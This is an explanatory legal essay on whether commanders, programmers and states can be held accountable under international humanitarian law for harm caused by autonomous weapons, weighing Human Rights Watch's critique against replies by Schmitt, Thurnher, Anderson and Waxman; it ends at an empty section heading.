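# Does existing law make humans answerable for autonomous weapons? The case made by Schmitt, Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman

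## What accountability gap do critics of autonomous weapons see?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies and armies have used a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Critics argue that if a more capable one did unlawful harm, such as killing civilians in an unlawful attack, the law could often hold no person or body answerable. They call this an accountability gap. The rules at stake belong to the law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law and which consists of the treaties and customary rules on how war may be fought.

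The charge gained wide attention with *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. Much of the report argues that machines could not tell civilians from fighters, or weigh civilian harm against military gain. Accountability takes up one short chapter near the end. The same partners then produced *Mind the Gap* (2015), a 38-page report on accountability alone. Human Rights Watch released it that April, ahead of a United Nations meeting in Geneva on the weapons.

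### Who picks the target

The definition above first appeared in November 2012 in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps it almost word for word. It classifies weapons by who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile. The pilot identifies a target, the missile locks on, and it then flies there and strikes without further help. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group that an operator can select, but not a model of tank, so a missile that searched for any tank of that model would not be semi-autonomous.

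Human-supervised weapons choose their own targets while a person watches and can override them. In *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) give two American examples, the Patriot system on land and the Aegis system at sea, which defend against missiles that arrive with little warning. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapon systems includes these supervised weapons too. Schmitt and Thurnher see the watching human as the only substantive difference between them and fully autonomous weapons.

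Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by the human's role in the decision "loop". A human in the loop must give the command to fire, while a human on the loop can only override the weapon. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. The organisation uses "fully autonomous weapon" for the out-of-the-loop kind and for any supervised weapon whose supervisor has no real chance to step in. Supervisors can have very little time to do so. The writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, put the time for overruling C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, at half a second. Thurnher himself had written in 2012 that an operator who merely rubber-stamps attacks provides no effective oversight. The critics' target is therefore narrower than the Pentagon's category. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous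 weapons did not yet exist, and it treated missile-defence guns as precursors.

### Three legal routes

Direct criminal liability falls on the person who commits, plans or orders a war crime. The main modern text is the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*, a 1998 treaty. Article 8 lists the war crimes, which include directing an attack at civilians and killing a fighter who has surrendered, and Article 25 limits the court's jurisdiction to human beings. The prosecutor must prove both the act and the mental element, meaning the accused person's state of mind. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. It says a person intends a result if he or she means to cause it, or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

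The word "will" matters because Article 30 does not plainly cover a commander who thinks a weapon may well fire on a hospital and launches it anyway. Lawyers call knowingly running such a risk recklessness, and they disagree over whether it is enough for war crimes under other rules. States also have their own duty to prosecute the gravest violations, known as grave breaches. This duty comes from Article 146 of the Fourth Geneva Convention and Articles 85 and 86 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

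Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be liable for a crime he or she never ordered. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* applies to a commander who had effective command and control over the forces that committed the crimes, and who knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or bring the offenders to justice. Article 86 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* has an older version, under which a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it or had information that should have alerted them. Article 87 adds a commander's duty to prevent and punish. Under all of these provisions, the superior's liability depends on a wrong that someone else has committed.

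State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for, and repair, unlawful acts of its armed forces, and it does not send individuals to prison. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Those rules contain no general requirement of a guilty mind, though the particular rule a state has broken may require one.

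### Why the critics think the criminal routes fail

Critics begin with the machine, which can perform an act that Article 8 describes, such as an attack on civilians, but cannot intend it. Human Rights Watch adds that no international tribunal has jurisdiction over a machine, and that punishing one would achieve nothing because it cannot suffer or learn from the penalty.

If a soldier murders civilians without warning, a commander who had no reason to expect it commits no crime, but the soldier can stand trial. If an autonomous weapon kills the civilians instead, the commander is still innocent, and there is nobody else to try. Human Rights Watch points out that until a commander has notice of the problem, the machine could repeat the unlawful act while no human had a duty to stop it.

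On the organisation's reading, the person who launched the weapon is directly liable only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. This holds whether the machine is seen as a soldier, in which case the commander did not order the particular attack, or as a tool, in which case the operator probably did not foresee what it would do. Programmers are in a similar position, because they cannot predict every choice the weapon will make in a complicated battle, and an unintended miscoding is not a war crime. Even if somebody did mean harm, the operator and programmer could each blame the other, and a prosecutor might struggle to show whose instructions led to the deaths.

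Against command responsibility Human Rights Watch raises four obstacles.

- **No underlying crime.** A superior answers for a subordinate's crime. A machine without a mental element commits none, so there may be nothing for the superior to answer for.
- **Knowledge.** The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to put a commander on notice. It is unclear whether one robot's past error would give notice about other robots with the same software, or whether a mistaken identification would give notice of a different kind of failure.
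- **Preventing or punishing.** Nobody can punish a machine, and a weapon that acts faster than human judgement may leave no time to prevent anything.
- **Effective control.** Lost communications, programming errors or sheer speed could stop a commander from calling off an attack, and formal authority over the weapon does not make up for that.

The objection about the missing crime is the neatest of these and probably the least important. It works only if the machine counts as a subordinate. A lawyer who regards the machine as a weapon does not need command responsibility to hold the person who launched it responsible, because the launch is that person's own act. Human Rights Watch anticipated this reply and answered that the operator would usually lack the mental element anyway. The criminal half of the argument therefore rests mostly on what the people around the weapon knew or should have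 known. The case law that Human Rights Watch relies on may make its conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is. The Yugoslavia tribunal refused to convict commanders who had merely been negligent in failing to find out about crimes, whereas the words "should have known" in Article 28 seem to set a stricter standard for commanders.

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch also makes a weaker argument, that punishing commanders or manufacturers would not change how the robots behave. That is true, but it is hard to see why it matters, since the purpose of punishing a commander who misuses a weapon is to make other commanders more careful about when they deploy it.

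### Civil suits

Victims might sue instead. Human Rights Watch concentrated on the United States because US courts are unusually open to plaintiffs and US companies are among the leaders in the technology. The US government is immune from suit unless it agrees otherwise. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits, but with exceptions for policy decisions (which probably include the choice of a weapon), combat activities, and claims that arise in a foreign country. Contractors share some of this protection. A manufacturer is not liable if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the manufacturer did not conceal a danger it knew about.

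The organisation's example is Iran Air Flight 655, the civilian airliner that the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Relatives of the dead sued, but the court held both the government and the maker of the ship's Aegis air-defence system immune because the deaths arose from combat. The case shows that the barrier to such suits is high, but also that autonomy did not create it, since the ship's officers, not the system, decided to fire.

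The technology also makes a defect hard to prove. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a manufacturing defect, since brakes that work as designed do not fail. A court cannot infer a defect from a civilian's death, because the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military targets that incidentally kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive, so the weapon may have worked as designed. A plaintiff who challenged the design itself would need expensive experts and perhaps a safer alternative weapon for comparison, and the government might well claim that the software is a state secret. Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without proof of fault, but thought that few governments would adopt one and that compensation without blame is not accountability anyway.

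### What the critics concede

Critics accept that some people would still face liability. A person who deploys an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a crime, and a manufacturer who builds one for that purpose very likely does too. A contractor who deliberately hides a known risk from the military loses its immunity.

The two reports differ somewhat on recklessness. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that command responsibility would likely apply to a commander who knew in advance of the potential for unlawful attacks on civilians and recklessly deployed the weapon anyway, and it called this "legally appropriate". On that view, the alleged gap consists mainly of harm that nobody intended or had reason to expect. By 2015 Human Rights Watch was arguing that command responsibility would never be available, because there would be no underlying crime, and that criminal liability would probably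 reach only people who specifically meant to break the law. This change makes the gap much wider, and it depends on the claim about the missing crime.

Human Rights Watch's largest concession is that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. It still sees a gap because by accountability it means personal accountability, which it believes deters offenders, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and avoids blaming a whole people. It quotes the Nuremberg tribunal of 1946: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Anyone who thinks a state's duty to answer and pay counts as accountability too will see a much smaller gap, so the disagreement is partly about what "accountability" means.

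### The scholars who replied

Two pairs of American legal scholars answered the critics in 2013. Michael Schmitt chaired the International Law Department of the US Naval War College, where Jeffrey Thurnher, a lieutenant colonel and lawyer in the US Army, was a military professor. A note in their article says the views are their own and not necessarily the Pentagon's. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman were civilian law professors at American University in Washington and Columbia, respectively, though Waxman had earlier held senior posts in the State and Defense Departments and at the National Security Council. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, they argued that a ban would fail and that existing legal norms could adapt.

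Both pairs agree that current law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such, and Anderson (2013) wrote in a blog post that Schmitt and Thurnher "have it right as a legal matter". They differ on accountability. Schmitt and Thurnher look for a responsible human behind the weapon, while Anderson and Waxman emphasize the responsibility of states and do not think every case must end in a criminal trial. Both pairs were responding to *Losing Humanity*, which has one short chapter on accountability. The four obstacles to command responsibility and the long analysis of civil suits appeared two years after they wrote.

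## Whom do Schmitt and Thurnher hold responsible, and does that cover harm nobody foresaw?

Schmitt and Thurnher hold responsible the people who decide how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it. They think the critics start from a false premise, because these people can answer for their decisions even if no human controls a particular attack. Schmitt's earlier version of the argument, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), mentioned only the programming. The joint article, published three months later, added the decision to launch, which matters more.

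### Judgment before launch

Many rules in the law of armed conflict require judgment. An attacker must decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, which precautions are feasible, and how much doubt about a target is too much. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that machines will probably not be able to make these judgments for the foreseeable future. Some lawyers conclude that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that humans will still make the judgments but will make them earlier.

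People make some of these decisions when they program the weapon. Its software might estimate how likely it is that a figure is a fighter, lowering the estimate if the figure is the size of a child and raising it if the figure is armed. Someone has to decide how much doubt should stop the weapon from firing. The standard is the doubt that would make a reasonable human attacker hesitate, so more doubt is acceptable during a battle than in a quiet district. The weapon then only compares its estimate with the threshold it was given. Schmitt and Thurnher liken these settings to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, and expect armies to make the settings stricter than the law requires.

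The decisive moment is when the commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must know the weapon's range and blast radius, as well as the thresholds programmed into it, and judge whether it will behave lawfully in that place. The legal test is whether the decision to deploy was reasonable. That depends on how accurately the weapon could assess its surroundings, how quickly those surroundings were changing, and whether the thresholds suited them.

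A deployment also generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since the last human input, because the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows. For example, a weapon's settings may rest on a study of how people in an area usually move about, and those habits change. If a weapon works underwater or through heavy jamming, the launch may be the last chance to adjust it.

Christopher Ford, a US Army lawyer, gives an example in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017) in which delay also makes causation hard to prove. An operator activates an anti-aircraft weapon in January, and it shoots down an airliner in April. If somebody programmed the weapon to attack the first airliner it met, the operator plainly caused the deaths. If it picked the airliner from among many aircraft, Ford thinks whether the operator caused them depends on whether the weapon could tell civilian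 aircraft from military ones, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in similar conditions.

### Who would stand trial

A person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is liable for them. So is a superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing to stop the weapon's use. Schmitt and Thurnher think people are much more likely to misuse an ordinary autonomous weapon than to program one to commit war crimes. In their view, an operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military target. Schmitt compares such a weapon to the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably,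 so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert.

A commander who orders the indiscriminate attack is liable too, as is a superior who knows it is coming and fails to stop it, or who learns of it afterwards and does not act against those responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher also cite the Pentagon's directive, which requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care", as a sign that the United States accepts this kind of accountability.

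Under this scheme, the superior answers for the crime of a human programmer or operator, which avoids Human Rights Watch's objection that there is no underlying crime. But if that person has committed no crime, the superior is not responsible either. The "should have known" test does not cover a commander who should have known only that the *weapon* would make mistakes.

Schmitt and Thurnher call it "spurious" to suggest that designers might be liable, unless they designed the weapon specifically to commit a war crime. This fits awkwardly with their account of human judgment, because in a weapon with fixed thresholds the designers made the judgment about doubt, yet the commander has to answer for it. That seems fair only if the commander knows the thresholds. Even a designer who intended a war crime might escape conviction. Ford reports that the scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack found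 no case law to support convicting someone of a war crime for acts that came before the armed conflict began.

### A bus at the edge of town

Suppose an army has a weapon that finds and attacks military vehicles. In tests, it misidentified 1 in 200 civilian vehicles as military in open country, and 1 in 10 in towns. A commander sends it after an enemy column at the edge of a town, expecting about three civilian vehicles to come into its view. It hits a bus and kills the passengers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake was 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With the same traffic in open country, it would have been 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%.

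If the commander deliberately used the weapon's known weakness to hit the bus, the commander committed the war crime of attacking civilians. Anyone who knowingly helped is also liable. Human Rights Watch would agree.

Suppose the commander meant to hit only the column, but knew from the test report that there was roughly a one-in-four chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and launched without a good reason for taking that risk. Schmitt and Thurnher write that "[a]ny recklessness or criminal misuse" will lead to accountability through the existing war crimes mechanisms. This launch was reckless, so they would presumably want the commander convicted, though a court might acquit.

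The case against the commander gets stronger as the weapon encounters more civilian vehicles. In the town centre, with 40 in view, the chance of at least one mistake is 98.5%. A prosecutor could then argue that the commander knew the weapon would hit civilians, which would satisfy Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*. Schmitt and Thurnher also have a second reason to worry about time, because even if nothing in the area changes, a weapon in open country has an 18% chance of a mistake after 40 civilian vehicles and an 87% chance after 400.

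A careless commander might skip the report's section on towns and assume that the open-country risk of 1.5% applied, when the real risk was 27%. The deployment would be unreasonable, and it would probably breach the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. But an unlawful attack is not automatically a war crime, and ordinary carelessness is generally not enough to make it one. The army could discipline the commander, and the state might owe compensation. An operator who pressed the button in good faith would have committed no crime either, so there would be no subordinate's crime for which a superior could be held responsible.

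Finally, suppose the commander used the weapon in open country, as the testers advised, and it attacked the bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody is criminally liable. Nobody is criminally liable either if the bus was simply the one vehicle in 200, but that harm was not unforeseen, because the commander accepted a small, known risk that the law may well allow. A commander who hears about the first bus and sends the weapon out again without finding out what went wrong is in a much worse legal position if it hits another.

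Schmitt and Thurnher's closing claim that "humans will always be accountable for the employment of autonomous weapon systems" is true of the decision to deploy, but not of every death that follows. They avoid the conclusion that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reaches in *War Torts* (2016). She argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and that in those cases nobody can or should face criminal charges.

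### Is recklessness enough?

Schmitt and Thurnher's argument about criminal responsibility depends heavily on the case of the reckless commander, since few people doubt the outcome when a commander intends the harm or when it is a pure accident. Whether a reckless commander is criminally liable varies with the treaty and the court.

Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the treaty, interprets the word to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. But for indiscriminate attacks, Article 85 requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause excessive harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher do not mention this requirement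 when they say that an operator who uses an undiscriminating weapon in a mixed area has committed a war crime.

The International Criminal Court is stricter. In the 2007 case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its pre-trial judges would have allowed the conviction of people who knew that their plan risked a crime and accepted that outcome. The court's appeals judges later required near certainty that the crime would occur. A conviction for attacking civilians may require still more. Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a 2008 decision of the court to support the claim that such crimes require direct intent. On that reading, if both commanders were aiming only at military vehicles, the one who ran a 27% risk goes free, and perhaps the one who ran a 98.5% risk does too.

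Ford sets a lower threshold, under which gross or culpable negligence can be enough but mere negligence is not. Ford takes this standard from Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslavia tribunal's first president, who described such negligence as conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Ford acknowledges that the *Rome Statute* appears to require more for some crimes, including intentional attacks on civilians.

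Ford's practical answer is testing, because a commander who has been told that a weapon cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters can hardly plead ignorance. But test results apply only to the conditions of the test. Ford points out that a weapon that is 98% accurate in dry, sunny weather may do much worse at night or in the rain. If our army had never tested its weapon in towns, nobody would know the 1-in-10 figure and the commander would be harder to convict, so inadequate testing would perversely protect commanders. The obvious remedy is for courts to treat the launch of an untested weapon among civilians as reckless in itself, but no such case has yet reached a court.

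A careless commander could be held liable for a machine's actions under command responsibility only if the machine counted as a "subordinate". Ford notes that prosecutors need not name individual subordinates if they can identify the unit that committed the crimes, but concludes that a machine is not a subordinate under the Geneva Conventions or their protocols. Even if it were, a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would not be under the commander's effective control.

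Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, takes two positions in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point. Mako first writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. Later, Mako calls it a "key accountability mechanism", under which commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that a *system* was likely to commit violations. Our careless commander would be convicted under that rule. Mako thinks the rule needs no new treaty, but a court would have to extend existing doctrine a long way to apply it.

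### Accidents without autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch complained in 2015 that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer who teaches at Duke University, replies in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016) that nobody can guarantee accountability. He argues that the legal tools are sufficient where accountability is appropriate, and that the rules for other weapons also apply to autonomous ones.

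Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that an accountability gap already exists when states use human soldiers. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, its operator is not a criminal. Neither is a soldier who fires at a vehicle in the genuine but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank. For Heller, an accountability gap is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one.

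It already exists on a considerable scale. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, including 14 staff of Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran it. CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, released its investigation the following April. The investigators concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building about 400 metres away that insurgents controlled, and they blamed human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment. The Press Herald reported that the hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the gunship had left at short notice without the list in its onboard systems.

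The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial, according to *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016). CENTCOM accepted that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Its commander, General Joseph Votel, told reporters that the lack of intent "takes it out of the realm of being considered a war crime" (*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*, 2016).

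This is incomplete as a legal explanation. If recklessness can be enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held, the absence of intent does not settle the matter. It also matters whether the crew or their commanders knowingly ran an unjustified risk, though perhaps they did not. Still, Kunduz makes it harder to share Schmitt and Thurnher's confidence that existing mechanisms will punish any recklessness, at least when an army investigates itself. It also supports Heller, since humans made the fatal mistake and nobody stood trial. An autonomous aircraft without the no-strike list might have hit the same hospital. The people who failed to load the list could still have been reprimanded, but there would have been no crew to discipline for misidentifying the building.

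Bo, replying to Heller, accepts that the gap in ordinary war is real but denies that it is inevitable. Bo attributes it partly to the law's focus on intended harm and partly to governments' unwillingness to pursue cases of unintended harm. Bo also doubts that anyone can measure whether autonomous weapons would widen the gap, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. This is a fair criticism of Heller's test, but it also applies to critics who assume that the gap would grow.

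### If AI changes

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that humans will continue to make the judgments that the law requires, "at least absent revolutionary change in artificial intelligence capabilities". That change has probably already happened, because AI can do far more in 2026 than it could in 2013. But their argument depends more on whether armies have let machines take over those judgments.

Bo discusses Gospel and Lavender, software that has proposed targets to the Israeli military in Gaza. These are not autonomous weapons, since a human approves each attack. But one source told the Israeli magazine *+972* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and spent about 20 seconds on each target. Bo concludes that the AI was doing the cognitive work. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, puts Lavender's error rate at 10%. Mako also writes that autonomous weapons use preset metrics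 to assess excessive harm, whereas humans would reason about the context. In that respect, Schmitt and Thurnher's account has held up better.

Their legal conclusion does not really depend on the condition. Approving a target in 20 seconds is still a human decision, and so is launching a weapon, however sophisticated it is. But Schmitt and Thurnher assumed that a person would assign numerical values to what the sensors detect, and that the commander would understand those values. When a system learns from examples, its effective thresholds come partly from the training data, and possibly nobody can say what they are. The commander then has little to rely on except test results, so more of the harm may resemble the unforeseeable fault in the bus example rather than recklessness. However, commanders now know that such systems can be unpredictable, which makes it harder to excuse launching one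 without good tests.

Bo expects the mental element for these crimes to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, so that trials would depend on whether the person who used the weapon could have foreseen and understood the danger. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department study centre in Honolulu, attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than the technology. This is close to Schmitt and Thurnher's view, but it shifts much of the blame from the commander to the organisation that bought the weapon and decided how thoroughly to test it. A criminal court limited to trying individuals cannot convict that organisation.

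## Why do Anderson and Waxman look to states more than to criminal trials?

Anderson and Waxman think the law of armed conflict protects civilians mainly by shaping how a whole army plans and fights, and much less by punishing individuals afterwards. They argue this in about a page of their Hoover essay, in reply to one of four common objections to autonomous weapons. This view leads them to accept that sometimes there may be no human to hold accountable, a conclusion Schmitt and Thurnher resist.

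### The argument of the Hoover essay

Anderson and Waxman argue that a designer or commander could still be personally accountable for a "grossly improper" decision about how to build or deploy a weapon. On designers, this goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher, who dismissed liability unless the designer set out to commit a war crime. Anderson and Waxman add that autonomy may leave better evidence, because programmers have to write their value judgments into code that investigators can read, whereas a soldier's reasons for firing exist only in the soldier's head. (This advantage shrinks when a system learns its thresholds from data.) They also praise the Pentagon's directive for its training rules.

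They then question the emphasis on trials, which come after the deaths and are only one of many ways to make armies obey the law. They write that the law has traditionally worked through the responsibility of each side in a war, which shows in how that side plans operations and what rules of engagement it issues. Governments also have to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and these reviews can have real effects, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. One decision at this level can govern thousands of attacks, for example if an army programs a weapon never to fire when it detects a person within a set distance of the target.

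Finally, if the law required a human culprit for every unlawful killing, it would have to forbid weapons that sometimes kill unlawfully when no human is to blame, even if those weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Anderson and Waxman think it would be wrong to give up that benefit for "an a priori principle that there always be a human to hold accountable". They would rather adapt the collective responsibility of each side, through how it plans operations, reviews weapons and justifies using a weapon in particular conditions.

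Schmitt and Thurnher need a responsible human behind every deployment, but Anderson and Waxman do not. If a hidden fault sends a weapon into a bus, Anderson and Waxman can admit that nobody is to blame and still defend the weapon, provided that it does less harm overall. They come closer to saying so in a later handbook chapter, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), where they describe how responsibility can "evaporate" because the soldier cannot be expected to understand the programming, the designers work under a different legal standard, and the planners cannot know exactly how the machine will behave in battle. They attribute this objection to critics, but they put it aside instead of refuting it.

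The weak point in Anderson and Waxman's argument is that they respond largely with ways to prevent harm, while the critics ask who will answer for harm already done. A good weapons review may save many lives, but it gives the families of the bus passengers nobody to hold to account. The 2017 chapter partly addresses this by adding that the law works best when "sanctions and pressures" penalize a side that breaks it. That is closer to accountability, though it depends on somebody being able and willing to impose the penalties.

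Human Rights Watch (2015) also objects on legal grounds, because the law of armed conflict requires personal accountability for grave breaches, and states cannot simply replace those prosecutions with better planning. But a grave breach requires a guilty mind, so the duty to prosecute does not arise when no human is criminally at fault for a killing. Existing law does not contain the principle that Anderson and Waxman reject, so the critics would have to defend it on moral grounds.

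### Do the weapons reduce harm?

The comparison of harms works only if autonomous weapons spare lives. Anderson and Waxman acknowledge this in brackets, writing "assuming there are any such gains", and they repeat the words in 2017.

Anderson and Waxman have some reasons to hope that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A machine feels no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to save itself. A faster weapon can also strike before civilians wander into the area. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit moving vehicles safely in towns, so the alliance asked the United States for drones. But humans piloted those drones remotely, so the example is better evidence for faster targeting than for autonomy. The Hoover essay also lists dangers, such as autonomous systems interacting in ways nobody predicted, or a supervisor having too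 little time to override an attack. It offers no data on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The 2017 chapter cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who treats the claim that machines could obey the law as a hypothesis to test by trying to build such machines.

Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, calls a ban a "moral mistake" because it would remove the chance of gaining benefits that "might or might not come about". This is a good argument for research but a much weaker one for sending a weapon into battle, because the army should first have to show that the benefits exist.

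The amount of harm may also depend on accountability. Suppose that on a certain kind of mission human crews unlawfully kill 100 civilians a year, and an autonomous weapon would kill 40. Anderson and Waxman would choose the weapon, even if some of the crews would have gone to prison and nobody will be punished for the 40 deaths. But the estimate of 40 depends on commanders being careful about where they send the weapon. Critics who value punishment as a deterrent expect commanders to take less care if they face no consequences when things go wrong. If deaths then rose above 100, the weapon would no longer reduce harm, which was the reason for choosing it. Reckless commanders might still face trial, so the worry is mainly about ordinary carelessness, which criminal law hardly covers even now.

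### Working with an Israeli military lawyer

Between the two pieces, Anderson and Waxman wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. The three concede that humans may be unable to predict what an autonomous system will decide, or even to reconstruct the decision afterwards. But they deny that this fundamentally changes the law, because soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand.

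In this paper Anderson and colleagues sound more like Schmitt and Thurnher. They write, in discussing the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians, that responsibility for an operation, including the choice of weapons, "belongs to the commander". They also think lower-ranking soldiers, who often know little about an attack beyond their own part, cannot be held accountable when reasonably planned precautions turn out to be inadequate. In an ordinary army, then, much of the responsibility already lies with the planners.

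They also propose regulation at three levels. Governments would eventually agree on an international instrument, each country would adopt its own rules and publish them as far as possible, and manufacturers and armed forces would work out detailed procedures. The international instrument could set out what commanders must know and ask before they use an autonomous weapon. Such a standard might do more for accountability than the paper suggests. The careless commander in the bus example skipped the part of the test report about towns. If an agreed standard had required commanders to read it, a disciplinary board or a foreign government with a claim against the commander's state could easily show that the commander had broken the rules.

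### Who can make a state pay?

A state's responsibility for its weapons is fairly easy to show. Crootof points out that an autonomous weapon's actions count as those of the state that fields it, whether a lawyer treats the weapon as equipment or as a kind of soldier. If those actions break international law, the state owes full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology.

But a state is responsible only if it has broken a rule, and many of the rules on attacks require only reasonable care. If the commander took every feasible precaution and a hidden fault caused the attack on the bus, the state can argue that it has broken no rule and owes nothing. State responsibility covers careless deployments that criminal law misses, but like criminal law, it may not cover accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

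Somebody also has to bring the claim. The obvious forum is the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, which hears cases only between states that have both consented. When Crootof wrote in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Victims depend on their own government to sue, and it may have political reasons not to. The families of those killed at the hospital in Kunduz would have needed help from the Afghan government, which was fighting alongside the United States.

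Suing in a national court is usually no easier. American law largely protects the US government from claims over combat, and relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued and lost. Courts elsewhere generally have to respect a foreign state's immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

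### Iran Air Flight 655

The attack on the same airliner shows what a determined government can achieve. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, which had chased gunboats into Iranian waters, shot down Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. By Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The case therefore tells us more about how states answer for deadly mistakes than about autonomy.

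The United States soon offered the families *ex gratia* payments, which involve no admission that the state owes anything. A US government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, records that the President was prepared to make them "for humanitarian reasons".

Iran instead took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The court's overview of the case, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, dates Iran's application to 17 May 1989. Iran alleged breaches of two aviation treaties, and the United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The judges were due to hear arguments on that objection in September 1994, but the two governments asked for a postponement so that they could negotiate. They dropped the case on 22 February 1996, before the court had decided whether it had jurisdiction or whether the United States had broken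 the law.

Under the *Settlement Agreement*, published by the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The total also covered other matters, including money from old bank accounts, according to a 1996 award by the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal, which settles disputes between the two countries. The agreement repeats American expressions of "deep regret" but contains no admission of fault. In return, Iran gave up all its claims over the incident, and both governments agreed that the deal would not be a legal precedent. According to The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane*, the State Department said that no US money would go to Iran's government, while Tehran announced the money as a payment to Iran.

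This gives Anderson and Waxman some support. The Navy publicly punished nobody, but the settlement gave the families substantial compensation, which a criminal conviction alone might not have done. However, the settlement took more than seven years and required a government willing to pursue the case. The United States also settled by choice, and no court ever held it responsible for what its sailors had done.

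### Crootof's war torts

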